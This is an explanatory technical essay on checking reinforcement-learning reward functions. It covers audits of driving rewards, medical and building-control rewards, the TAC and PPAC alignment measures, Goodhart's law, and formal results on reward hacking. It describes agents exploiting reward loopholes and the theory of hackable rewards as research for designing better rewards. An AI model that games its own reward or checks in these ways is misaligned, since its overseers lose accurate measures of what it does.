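The two remaining rewards rank crashing, parking and arriving correctly, so the third check asks how much risk they tolerate. Isele and co-authors published one of them in 2018, for cars crossing intersections. The agent gets −0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and 1 for reaching the other side. A run ends after 20 seconds at the latest. Knox and colleagues assumed that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and that a crash comes after 10 steps. The three returns are then

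$$G_{\text{crash}} = 10 \times (-0.01) - 10 = -10.1,$$
$$G_{\text{parked}} = 100 \times (-0.01) = -1,$$
$$G_{\text{arrive}} = 20 \times (-0.01) + 1 = 0.8.$$

Let $q$ be the probability of a crash at which driving and staying parked tie:

$$(1-q) \times 0.8 + q \times (-10.1) = -1, \quad \text{so} \quad q = \frac{1.8}{10.9} \approx 0.165.$$

The reward function therefore prefers driving to waiting unless the car crashes on more than about one crossing in six.

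To compare this with human drivers, Knox and colleagues converted it to a distance. At the tie, the car completes about 5.06 crossings for each crash, and the crash itself covers half a crossing. A crossing is roughly 20 metres long, so the car travels

$$(5.06 + 0.5) \times 0.02 \text{ km} \approx 0.11 \text{ km per collision}.$$

The reward for driving through a crowd is the strictest of the nine, and it scores driving and parking equally at about 1 km per collision. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated a collision rate for drunk US drivers aged 16 and 17. They took the police-reported rate for that age group and multiplied it by 37, an estimate of the effect of being over the alcohol limit. Under the crowd-driving reward, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as those drivers and still score as well as a parked car. Under the seven rewards that rank a crash above parking,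 driving scores higher than parking at any accident rate.

The comparison is rough because police never hear about many minor collisions, and an intersection is more dangerous per kilometre than an ordinary stretch of road. But these differences are unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000, and few people would accept a crash on one crossing in six in any case. To match the drunk teenagers' rate of about one collision per 2,000 km, the intersection reward would need a collision penalty of around 180,000 instead of 10.

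The result also depends on what counts as doing nothing. Isele and co-authors allowed 60 seconds for crossings where the car's view was blocked. If a successful crossing still took 4 seconds, the parked car's return would fall to −3, and the tolerated crash risk would rise from 17% to 35%. If doing nothing instead meant leaving the car at home, for a return of 0, the tolerated risk would be 7%. A designer should therefore use the alternative people would actually choose as the baseline.

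*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* points out that a fixed collision penalty treats a slow scrape the same as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. The crowd-driving reward avoids this by making the penalty grow with the square of the speed, so a collision at 10 metres per second is penalised about 43 times as heavily as one at 1.35 metres per second, the speed used in the audit's estimate. If a reward has only one collision penalty, the designer can repeat the risk check for each kind of crash to see which one the penalty fits.

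### Loopholes

A loophole is unwanted behaviour that the reward function rewards. The fourth check often starts from something odd a trained agent has done, but a designer can also imagine a run. The designer estimates the run's return, changes the run just enough to remove the unwanted behaviour, and estimates the return again. If the original run has the higher return, the reward function probably has a loophole.

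According to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, many driving rewards measure progress by speed or distance travelled, so the agent can earn reward while driving in circles or away from its destination. Straight-line distance to the goal is a better measure but can be misleading on a winding road. The review recommends measuring distance along the route.

Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving rewards. They suggest that the designers, who worked by trial and error, would have noticed and removed any. A subtle loophole, such as the pull towards the middle of the track in the racing game, is harder to see because it only limits how well the agent does.

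A reward function for a complicated task is hard to check for loopholes by hand because there are too many possible runs to imagine. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) automates part of the search. The designer describes the reward as a small state machine, with states such as "unsafe" or "uncomfortable", and combines it with a model of the vehicle. Software then tests whether rules about the reward hold in the combined model. One rule is that no reward may increase once the car is in an unsafe situation. Another is that the comfort reward must fall when acceleration or turning passes 80% of its maximum. When a rule fails, the software returns a counterexample, so the designer can see the problem before training starts. The method covers only the situations in the vehicle model, and the designer still has to think of the rules.

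### Missing and redundant attributes

An attribute is an outcome that the reward measures, such as fuel consumption. If the reward omits an outcome, the agent is indifferent to it. For example, if a driving reward increases with progress but has no term for the passengers' experience, the agent may accelerate and brake as hard as the car allows.

Knox and colleagues compared the ten closely studied rewards with a list of eight attributes: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on the world outside the car. They judged that all ten lacked at least one. Time, collisions and progress appeared most often. The exercise was, by their own account, highly subjective. For example, the crowd-driving reward penalises acceleration and delay, which might count as a rough measure of fuel use. Its acceleration penalty also covers some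 of the passengers' discomfort, but not their fright when the car brakes safely but late.

The 2021 version of the paper classifies missing attributes as a warning. The 2023 journal version reclassifies them as a fault, for a total of five faults and three warnings. The change seems reasonable when everyone agrees that the attribute matters, but a warning is more accurate when they don't.

Adding the attribute isn't always simple. The share of the route covered, an obvious measure of progress, can miss differences that matter to passengers. Knox and colleagues compare a car that always stops exactly halfway with one that completes half its trips and never sets out on the others. Both score 0.5 on average, but most passengers would choose the car that sometimes cancels over one that always strands them. Obeying the law is also hard to add, because the penalties for breaking it include fines,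 lost time and even prison sentences, and there is no obvious way to convert them to a common unit.

One way to combine such attributes is to price them all in money, as government agencies already do for the risk of death. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, a figure used to put a dollar value on a small reduction in the risk of a fatal accident. Knox and colleagues knew of no driving reward that used money in this way.

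Redundancy is the opposite problem. Suppose a reward has one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs. Both count collision damage to the car, so that damage weighs more than the designer intended. The designer can't simply delete one penalty, because the collision penalty also covers injuries and the repair penalty also covers ordinary wear. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to other objects and repair costs, then dropping the repair part because the repair penalty already covers it.

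### How the designer chose and reported the reward

The seventh check is whether the reward was designed by trial and error, which is a warning sign because it can overfit the reward. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the ones they used for tuning, which gives it more time to find behaviour that nobody saw during the tests. They accept trial and error for tuning a separate shaping function, and for correcting the reward when an agent's behaviour shows that the designer's original idea of success was wrong.

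The last check is whether the publication states the reward function, the discount factor, the conditions that end a run and the length of a time step. Only 1 of the 10 closely studied papers described all four thoroughly. Without these details, nobody else can calculate the returns used in the earlier checks. The details can also change the results substantially, as when a different time limit doubled the crash risk acceptable under the intersection reward.

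Omissions also cause trouble for people who want to reuse a reward. Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, based their reward on that of an earlier system, Gigaflow. They note that the Gigaflow paper makes conflicting statements about the reward at stop lines, so they aren't sure whether their version matches the original.

### What the audit supports

The audit is good evidence that driving reward functions published at leading venues often failed simple checks. It is weaker evidence about other fields, although Knox and colleagues suspect that the same faults are widespread. The papers are from 2020 or earlier, and most of the counts rest on small numbers and some judgement. Whether a term is shaping is often debatable, but there is less room for dispute about how a reward function ranks a crash against parking, because the ranking is calculated from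 published weights.

That arithmetic relied on assumptions, some of which raise the crashing car's return relative to the parked car's. For example, Knox and colleagues assumed that the car drives very well until it crashes. In most of the seven cases, the gap between the two returns is wide enough that this hardly matters. Discounting probably wouldn't correct the rankings, because it shrinks the penalty for a later crash. With a discount factor of 0.99 and steps of 0.1 seconds, a crash 30 seconds ahead counts for only about 5% of its penalty.

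The audit doesn't show that agents trained on these rewards drove badly. All nine rewards rank arriving above both crashing and parking, so an agent can learn to drive safely under any of them if the road allows it and training works well. The misranking matters when the agent can't avoid all crashes.

It is often hard to tell from the publications whether the reward or the training was at fault, because only three of the eight with shaped rewards reported the agents' returns. When a car crashes often, a low return means that training failed to maximise the reward, while a high return means that the reward is probably to blame.

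### Rewards published since the audit

No later audit seems to have repeated the eight checks and counted the failures. The closest work is in reviews that catalogue reward terms. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* names nine driving papers that leave out comfort. It also finds that most of the papers it covers add up their terms, and that none adapts the reward to the driving context. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists heading alignment and smooth steering among commonly used terms. Rewarding a car for pointing along the road is advice on how to drive, so the kind of shaping that Knox and colleagues criticised is still common.

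The result of a check can also depend on which trajectories the designer compares. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) uses a driving reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.75 for each collision. A car that crashes once and never arrives gets −0.75, which is correctly below the 0 for staying parked. But runs in this simulator continue after a collision. Without discounting, a car that crashes once and then arrives gets 0.25, which ranks above staying parked. The reward would favour setting out even if the car averaged 1.3 collisions per completed trip.

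Sisask et al. still reward agents for driving near the centre of the road, but the strength of this term and the exact line that gets the most reward vary at random from agent to agent. At the highest strength, an agent that drives one metre off that line for about 95 steps loses as much reward as it gets for reaching a waypoint. They vary both because they want the simulated roads to contain many kinds of driver. This is a fair reason to use the term to produce traffic, but it wouldn't justify using the same term to define good driving.

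Several recent reward functions in health care concern sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *medR* (2026) describes the simplest common design, which gives 100 if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies. *Beyond Prediction* (2025) discusses what health care rewards leave out, including organ support and the patient's comfort.

*Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) adds a penalty that raises the same question as the one for changing lanes. Its reward gives 15 for survival, −15 for death and −10 for violating treatment guidelines. It then multiplies the total by 0.1 and clips it to the range from −2 to 2. Leaving out the smaller step-by-step terms, the possible totals are:

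| | Patient survives | Patient dies |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment follows the guidelines | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Treatment violates the guidelines | 0.5 | −2 |

If the recommended treatment gives the patient a 50% chance of survival, its expected reward is 0. A treatment outside the guidelines earns the same reward only if the patient's chance of survival is 80%. Few doctors would reject a treatment that raised the chance of survival from 50% to 75% because a guideline advised against it. The penalty is meant to discourage implausible treatments. An agent that learns from simulated patients might otherwise choose a strange treatment that works only because the simulation is wrong. A designer who wants that protection could keep the penalty in a separate function and report how often it overrides the patient's chance of survival.

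Rewards based on organ function have a different weakness. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds its reward from the SOFA score, which doctors use to summarise how badly a patient's organs are failing. Part of the score depends on the dose of drugs that raise blood pressure, because sicker patients usually need more of them. An agent that controls the dose can therefore improve the score by giving less of the drug, before the patient's condition has changed. This may not increase the total reward, since undertreatment may make the patient worse and lower later rewards. A designer can still spot this possible loophole by reading the definition of the score.

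Rewards for heating and cooling usually weigh energy costs against comfort. According to *PIRS* (2026), a survey by Togashi found that most of these rewards are specific to one problem and rarely transfer to other building types or climates. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) also warns that the weights transfer poorly. As one alternative, it describes taking a requirement out of the reward and enforcing it as a fixed limit outside the agent.

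The reward in *Quantifying the Energy Floor* (2026) is worth putting through the redundancy check. It weights comfort at 0.2, energy cost at 0.4 and carbon emissions at 0.4. If electricity prices and the carbon content of the supply stay constant, cost and emissions both rise in proportion to energy use, so they act as one term with a weight of 0.8. The agent would then gain from letting comfort fall to its worst score whenever that saved more than a quarter of the maximum energy use. If prices and carbon content vary from hour to hour, the two terms measure different things and both may belong in the reward.

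The agent trained on this reward nevertheless ran the simulated building for $37.18 a day with no comfort violations. Comfort was presumably cheap to maintain in that simulation, so the same weights could give a different result in a building harder to heat.

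## Measuring how far a reward function agrees with a stakeholder

The preference-order check and the driver's test both give yes-or-no answers. A designer choosing between two imperfect reward functions also needs to know which is closer to what the stakeholder wants. In a 2024 workshop paper, Muslimani and colleagues proposed a measure called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC). It compares how a person ranks a set of trajectories with how a reward function and discount factor rank them. The score runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. A designer can calculate it without knowing the correct reward function or training an agent on the candidate.

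### Calculating the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

The full procedure, which Muslimani and colleagues set out in 2025, has five steps:

1. Collect trajectories that show clearly different behaviour and share a start state. Lotteries over trajectories can go in too.
2. Ask the stakeholder to rank them, with ties allowed.
3. Calculate the return of each trajectory, or the expected return of each lottery, and rank them from highest to lowest.
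4. Go through the pairs and note whether the two rankings agree, disagree or contain a tie.
5. Put the counts into the formula

$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}.$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs on which the rankings agree, and $Q$ is the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ is the number of pairs that tie only in the ranking by return, and $Y_0$ is the number that tie only in the stakeholder's ranking. The formula is Kendall's tau-b, which adjusts Kendall's tau for ties.

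In the driving example, most people rank the options as safe arrival, parked, risky driving (with its 10% chance of a crash), crash. The reward function with returns of 10, 0 and −50 swaps the middle two, so the rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one:

$$\text{TAC} = \frac{5 - 1}{\sqrt{6 \times 6}} = \frac{4}{6} \approx 0.67.$$

When there are no ties, the two rankings agree on a share $(1 + \text{TAC})/2$ of the pairs. A score of 0.67 therefore means they agree on about five pairs in six, and a score of 0 means they agree on half, the average for a random ranking.

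The stakeholder doesn't have to compare every pair, because the formula uses only the pairs they do compare. This saves time, but a designer who never asked them to compare risky driving with parking would get a perfect score of 1 from the other five pairs.

The formula doesn't work when the reward function gives every trajectory the same return. Both $P$ and $Q$ are then 0, and if the stakeholder has no ties, the denominator is also 0. This can happen with a sparse reward if every trajectory in the set is a failure.

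### What a single score hides

The one disagreement in the driving example is about a crash, but the formula counts it the same as a disagreement about which of two safe trips was slightly smoother. The next table shows how six reward functions score against the same human ranking.

| Returns for arriving, parking and crashing | Expected return of risky driving | Agree | Disagree | Tie | TAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
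| 10, 0, −1 | 8.9 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 10, 0, −50 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 10, 0, −90 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 10, 0, −990 | −90 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10, 0, 0 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| −1, 0, −50 | −5.9 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |

Crash values of −1 and −50 both score 0.67, although the first allows a crash on 10 trips in 11 and the second on 1 trip in 6. A car trained on the first row's reward function could kill a passenger. The reward function in the last row also scores 0.67, but a car trained on it would be useless to a passenger because it would never leave the driveway.

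A designer can also raise the score without improving the reward function. Suppose they add six more safe trips of different lengths, with returns between 5 and 10, and the reward function ranks them all correctly. There are now 45 pairs and still only one disagreement, so the score for a crash value of −50 rises from 0.67 to 43/45, or 0.96. Scores are therefore comparable only between reward functions tested on the same set of trajectories, and no score shows that a reward function is safe to use. Anyone who calculates the score should also read the pairs on which the reward function and the stakeholder disagree, because one of them may be reason enough to reject the reward function.

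Muslimani and colleagues also warn that the score can mislead a designer if the stakeholder's answers don't reflect what they really believe.

### Choosing the trajectories

If all the trajectories show similar behaviour, the score can't reveal faults that appear only in other kinds of behaviour. Muslimani and colleagues suggest collecting varied trajectories, which could come from agents partly trained on different reward functions, from human demonstrations, or from programs trained to imitate people.

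In Hungry-Thirsty, a gridworld where an agent has to drink before it can eat, the researchers stopped training some agents early and recorded their runs. They sorted the runs into three groups by the number of steps on which the agent wasn't hungry (fewer than 30, 30 to 59, and 60 or more) and drew four runs at random from each group.

They then tested whether 12 trajectories are enough. They calculated the TAC of 54 reward functions from 1,200 trajectories, using the task metric in place of a stakeholder. They repeated the calculation with smaller samples and measured how well the new scores correlated with the originals, averaging over 50 samples of each size.

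| Trajectories in the sample | Average correlation with the scores from 1,200 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| 12 | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 500 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The correlation is again Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties, 0.83 means that a sample of 12 trajectories orders two reward functions the same way as the full set about 91% of the time. The standard deviation shows that some samples of 12 do noticeably worse. With 25 trajectories, this agreement rises to about 96%, and the result depends much less on which trajectories are sampled.

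Ranking trajectories takes up the stakeholder's time. Sorting 12 trajectories by comparing two at a time can take at least 29 comparisons, and sorting 25 can take at least 84. Sorting 1,200 could take over 10,000, more than anyone would agree to make.

The test shows only that a small sample can replace a large one collected in the same way. All the trajectories came from a single layout, with food and water in adjacent corners. Booth and colleagues found that human-written rewards failed much more often when food and water were in opposite corners. If a reward function goes wrong only on long walks between the two, neither 12 nor 1,200 trajectories from the adjacent-corner layout would reveal the fault. A warehouse robot also has far more ways to fail than an agent with two needs on 16 squares, so 12 trajectories shouldn't be a general rule.

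The definition of the TAC covers lotteries, but in both user studies described below the expert's preferences concerned single recorded runs. Such preferences don't reveal how much risk a person accepts, so anyone who uses the TAC where accidents are possible should include some lotteries, such as a 1% chance of a crash, even though the stakeholder can't watch a lottery on video.

### How often human-written rewards are misaligned

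The aims of the 2024 workshop paper included measuring how common and how severe misalignment is in human-written reward functions, and how it affects training. *Evaluating the Alignment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, a student poster from the same research group, gives some figures on how common it is. For the poster, produced in a 2024 summer research programme, Khandoker, Muslimani and Taylor compared human-written rewards for Hungry-Thirsty with the task metric. They counted 5% of the reward functions as misaligned on high-performing trajectories and 78% on low-performing ones.

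Khandoker and colleagues don't define the score below which a reward function counts as misaligned, so neither percentage means much on its own. The contrast between the two is more useful, and it is easy to see how it could arise. Consider the reward [−1, 0, 0.5, 1], in the order [hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, neither], and two poor runs of 200 steps:

| Run | Steps not hungry | Return without discounting |
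|---|---|---|
| Eats for 10 steps, then wanders about hungry and thirsty for 190 | 10 | $10 \times 1 + 190 \times (-1) = -180$ |
| Stays at the water, always hungry and never thirsty | 0 | $200 \times 0 = 0$ |

The task metric ranks the first run higher, but the reward function gives the second a much higher return. When an agent eats for much of a run, the eating steps account for more of the return, so the two rankings are more likely to agree. In a poor run the agent eats little, so the order depends on thirst.

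An untrained agent that compared these two runs would learn to stay at the water, and it might never discover the good behaviour that the reward function ranks correctly.

### Choosing between two reward functions

A score like this is useful only if it leads people to better reward functions. Muslimani and colleagues tested this in their 2025 study, which asked 11 practitioners to choose between finished reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty. Each participant made four choices with no help, four with the TAC of both rewards, and four with the TAC and a plot showing where each reward's ranking differed from the expert's.

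| | No help | TAC | TAC and plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the better reward | 65% | 93% | 95% |
| Workload, on a scale from 1 to 7 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Average time | 11.0 minutes | 5.6 minutes | 6.6 minutes |

The improvements in accuracy and workload were statistically significant, but the time savings were not after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The times also leave out the work of producing the expert's ranking.

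However, the researchers ranked the 12 trajectories by the task metric instead of asking an expert, and they used the same metric to decide which reward in each pair trained better agents. A participant could do well simply by picking the reward with the higher score. The experiment is therefore good evidence that, in this gridworld, reward functions that agree with the metric's ranking of trajectories tend to train agents that do well on the metric. It doesn't test how well the method works when the ranking comes from a person who is unsure or inconsistent.

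In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse reward spent fewer than 2 of 200 steps not hungry by the end of training, compared with about 30 to 52 steps for the better reward. In the remaining pair, the figures were close, at 31 and 39 steps. The results show that the score helps people avoid a reward that fails almost completely, but they are weaker evidence that it helps them choose between two rewards that both work fairly well.

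Eight of the 11 participants liked the version with the plot best. One said it showed "exactly which trajectories were aligned vs not". Two people liked the score without the plot least because it lacked detail. Their complaint is reasonable, since a participant who sees only the number can't tell a trivial disagreement from a serious one.

### Tuning eight weights

In the 2026 study by Muslimani and colleagues, practitioners set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander. The stakeholder preferences came from one author, who watched 148 pairs of video clips without seeing any rewards or metrics and chose the better clip in each pair. The practitioners saw 15 of these pairs, picked at random.

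Five people saw only the clips' returns, and the other six also saw the TAC after every change to the weights. A run counted as a success if the spacecraft landed with at least one leg on the pad.

With the TAC, agents landed on the pad in 63% of runs on average. Without it, they did so in 20%. The individual results vary widely:

| Saw the TAC while tuning | TAC of the final reward | Runs that landed on the pad |
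|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.81 | 99% |
| Yes | 0.76 | 100% |
| Yes | 0.75 | 60% |
| Yes | 0.73 | 17% |
| Yes | 0.62 | 100% |
| Yes | 0.42 | 0% |
| No | 0.68 | 0% |
| No | 0.64 | 99% |
| No | 0.61 | 0% |
| No | 0.41 | 0% |
| No | 0.24 | 0% |

The reported p-value for the difference between the groups is 0.042, from a one-sided test, which tests only whether the score helps. A two-sided test on the same figures gives about 0.08. With groups of six and five, a single different result in either group could change the conclusion, so the study is encouraging but far from decisive.

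The 11 scores and 11 landing rates in the table have a Kendall's tau-b correlation of 0.51. Higher scores tended to go with more landings, but there were large exceptions.

The person who scored 0.73 gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. An untrained agent rarely earns such a sparse reward by chance, which probably explains why only 17% of runs reached the pad. The TAC measures whether a reward function ranks behaviour correctly, not how easily an agent can learn from it.

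Another exception involves two people with similar weights. Both gave 10 for a safe landing, −10 for a crash, 1 for each leg that touched the ground and the same weight to approaching the pad. One of them, who scored 0.68, also subtracted 0.1 for every step on which an engine fired, and agents trained on that reward never landed on the pad. The other, who scored 0.62, did not penalize fuel use, and agents trained on that reward always landed there.

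The two rewards differed in other ways, such as the penalty for tilting, but the fuel penalty may well be the cause. Firing one engine for 200 steps loses 20 points, which is the whole difference between landing safely and crashing, so an agent could score higher by crashing early. Booth and colleagues often found this mistake about accumulated reward.

The author's preferences may even have favored this mistake. When both clips in a pair showed failures, the author chose the better failure, for example preferring a quick crash that saved fuel to hovering before an inevitable crash. A penalty for fuel use helps a reward function match these preferences and so raises its TAC. TAC gives a pair of failures as much weight as a pair in which one spacecraft lands and the other crashes, although participants were told that landing on the pad came first.

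Participants who saw the score rated the work as less demanding than those who didn't (2.8 versus 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 7). They still made 44 adjustments on average, compared with 50 without the score. Muslimani and colleagues concluded that tuning by hand remains laborious, and then developed Soft-TAC, a version of the TAC that a program can maximise directly.

### Measures that need the true reward

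Older measures compare a candidate reward function with the true one rather than with a person's ranking. Wang, Ou and colleagues describe three of these measures in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*.

Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) compares two reward functions over a fixed collection of transitions, which are single steps from one state to the next. It first converts both functions to a standard form that removes any potential-based shaping, then calculates how strongly their rewards correlate over the transitions. The collection may include steps that can't happen, such as a car jumping from one street to another, and the rewards for those steps affect the result.

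Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) avoids this problem by using only transitions that the environment allows, but calculating it requires knowledge of how the environment works. Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) generalises both measures and has stronger theoretical guarantees.

A practitioner who had the true reward function would usually train on it, so these measures are of limited use for designing a reward from scratch. They are more useful in research, where the experimenter knows the true reward and wants to test a method for recovering it. They could also show whether a modified reward has drifted from an original that people trust. The TAC can do this too if the original function's ranking replaces the stakeholder's.

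A high correlation between two reward functions can also hide a large difference in how much risk they make worthwhile. Suppose the true reward is −990 for a crash and the candidate gives −50, while both give 10 for arriving and 0 for staying parked. If each outcome is a single transition and all three count equally, the correlation is 0.99. Yet driving has a higher expected reward than staying parked at any crash risk below 1 in 6 under the candidate, but only below 1 in 100 under the true reward. The candidate's TAC is 0.67 if the options being ranked include a drive with a 10% crash risk.

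### The Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient

Wang and colleagues argue that comparing pairs of trajectories is too coarse, and they propose the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC) as an improvement. PPAC starts from a set of trajectory pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected run from the same start state. It doesn't need the true reward or an agent trained on the candidate reward function.

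A program first learns to imitate the rejected runs, which gives it a poor policy. From the preferred runs, it estimates the value of each action to an expert. It then improves the poor policy in small steps, using the rule

$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_k(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\big(\hat{A}(s,a)/\alpha\big).$$

Here $\hat{A}(s,a)$ is the estimated advantage of action $a$, meaning how much better it is than the current policy's average choice in state $s$, and $\alpha$ controls the step size. If the policy chooses equally often between two actions with advantages of 1 and −1, one update with $\alpha = 1$ raises the probability of the better action from 50% to 88%.

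Repeating the update produces a series of policies that goes from the rejected behaviour to the expert's. Wang and colleagues prove that, when the estimates are exact, each policy is better than the one before. The program runs several of these policies from each start state and ranks them by their average return under the candidate reward. It then compares that ranking with the order in which it produced the policies, using Spearman's rank correlation, another measure that ranges from −1 to 1. The PPAC is the average correlation over all the pairs in the data. With five policies, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9.

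They tested the measure on two tasks, building five reward functions for each. In one task, an agent has to fetch a key and open a door on a small grid. In the other, a simulated robot has to run fast. STARC measures a distance, so lower values are better, while higher values are better for the TAC and the PPAC.

| Reward function | STARC, door | STARC, running | TAC, both tasks | PPAC, door | PPAC, running |
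|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| True reward with potential-based shaping | 1.32 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for an unrelated goal | 1.66 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for an unrelated goal | 1.73 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Constant (door) or random (running) | 1.60 | 1.89 | −1 | −0.94 | −0.93 |

The PPAC ranked the reward functions in the expected order on both tasks. In theory, the STARC distance between the shaped reward and the true one should be 0, but the measured distance was well above that. On the running task, STARC even placed a faulty reward closer to the true reward than the harmless shaped one. The theory may still be sound, since the error could come from estimating the rewards' standard form.

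The TAC gave a perfect score to both reward functions that give points for an unrelated goal. This is a failure, but the choice of trajectories explains much of it. All the preferred runs came from a fully trained agent and all the rejected runs from a half-trained one, so every comparison tested whether the reward function scored the fully trained agent higher. A bonus for visiting the wrong square can't change that result unless some runs collect enough of it. The TAC might have detected the fault with a more varied set of runs, which Muslimani and colleagues recommend. The PPAC had an advantage here because it generated its own intermediate policies.

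The PPAC also makes the stronger assumption that a single expert behaving optimally produced every preferred run, and one worse policy produced every rejected run. The Lunar Lander preferences would violate this, because a quick crash was sometimes the preferred clip. The program would then learn to treat crashing as expert behaviour. The stakeholder also never sees the generated policies, so nobody checks whether the stakeholder would rank them in the same order.

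The method needs a simulator, or some other safe way to run the policies, and enough data to estimate the value of the expert's actions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that poor estimates undermine the guarantee of steady improvement, and that a high score is evidence for a reward function only within the range of behaviour that the supplied trajectories cover.

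## How optimising a slightly wrong reward makes outcomes worse

A reward function can match a stakeholder's preferences on every run that anyone compares and still produce bad behaviour, because training changes which runs occur. The agent searches for behaviour with a higher return and may find some that nobody considered when checking the reward.

In an invented example, a delivery robot divides up to 10 units of effort between speed and care. The true value of its work is the square root of its speed plus the square root of its care, but the reward counts only speed.

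| Speed | Care | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 4.45 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

At first the robot has effort to spare, so it can speed up without becoming less careful, and the reward and the true value rise together. At 6 units of speed and 4 of care, it has no effort left and can go faster only by taking less care. Customers then lose more from the reduced care than they gain from the extra speed. A designer who watched only robots with spare effort would have no reason to doubt the reward.

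This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. People often state it as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of exams. Exam results usually reflect what students know, but students under enough pressure to do well may cheat, which raises their marks without adding to their knowledge.

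### Leaving out something people care about

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) proves a general version of the robot's problem. In its model, a person's utility increases with each of several attributes of the world, such as speed and care. Each attribute has a minimum, and a constraint limits how much of them all is possible at once. The robot's reward increases with each attribute it counts but omits at least one. The utility, reward and constraint functions are continuous, and the robot keeps raising its reward towards the maximum it can reach.

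If the robot settles in one state, every attribute omitted from the reward is at its minimum there. If an omitted attribute such as care were above its minimum, the robot could give up a little of it and use the freed resources to go faster, so it wouldn't have finished optimising.

Whether reaching the minimum lowers the true value depends on the starting point. In the example, full optimisation lowers the true value from 4.00 to 3.16. But if the robot had started with only 2 units each of speed and care, the true value would have risen from 2.83 to 3.16, even with no care left at the end.

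A second theorem gives conditions for unlimited harm. For any level of utility, however low, the robot eventually brings utility to or below that level if some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem also requires that states far enough away in any direction be either infeasible or undesirable. Formally, for every utility level $u$, the set of feasible states with utility at least $u$ must be compact.

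Diminishing returns are one way to meet this requirement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by how much of the constraint the increase uses up. Roughly, the requirement holds if each sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. Without diminishing returns, leaving out an attribute may do no harm. For example, if the true value were speed plus care, it would be 10 at both (6, 4) and (10, 0).

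Optimising an incomplete reward can also help at first. Suppose the robot starts with 2 units of speed and 8 of care. Rewarding speed alone raises the true value from 4.24 to its maximum of 4.47, at 5 units of each, after which more speed lowers it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small increases in such a reward raise utility if the reward includes the attributes with the highest sensitivities and the robot wastes nothing.

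They also show that the problem disappears if the robot leaves the omitted attributes unchanged. With care fixed at 4, the delivery robot would stop at 6 units of speed, where the true value is 4.45. They acknowledge that this is hard to do when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown.

### When two reward functions can conflict

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether any imperfect reward is safe to optimise. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

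$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the expected return under one reward function and lowers it under the other. The two reward functions are unhackable if no two policies in the set conflict in this way. A tie under one of the rewards doesn't count as a conflict.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable because cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does, because any plan with a higher score cleans at least as many rooms.

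Even that reward becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, every day, and another cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on 90% of days. The first policy earns more reward per day than the second (1 versus 0.9) but is worth less to the owner (1 versus 1.9).

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is very general. Two reward functions are unhackable if no change of policy raises expected return under one while lowering it under the other. In any environment with finitely many states and actions, two reward functions are unhackable on the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random) only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same expected return.

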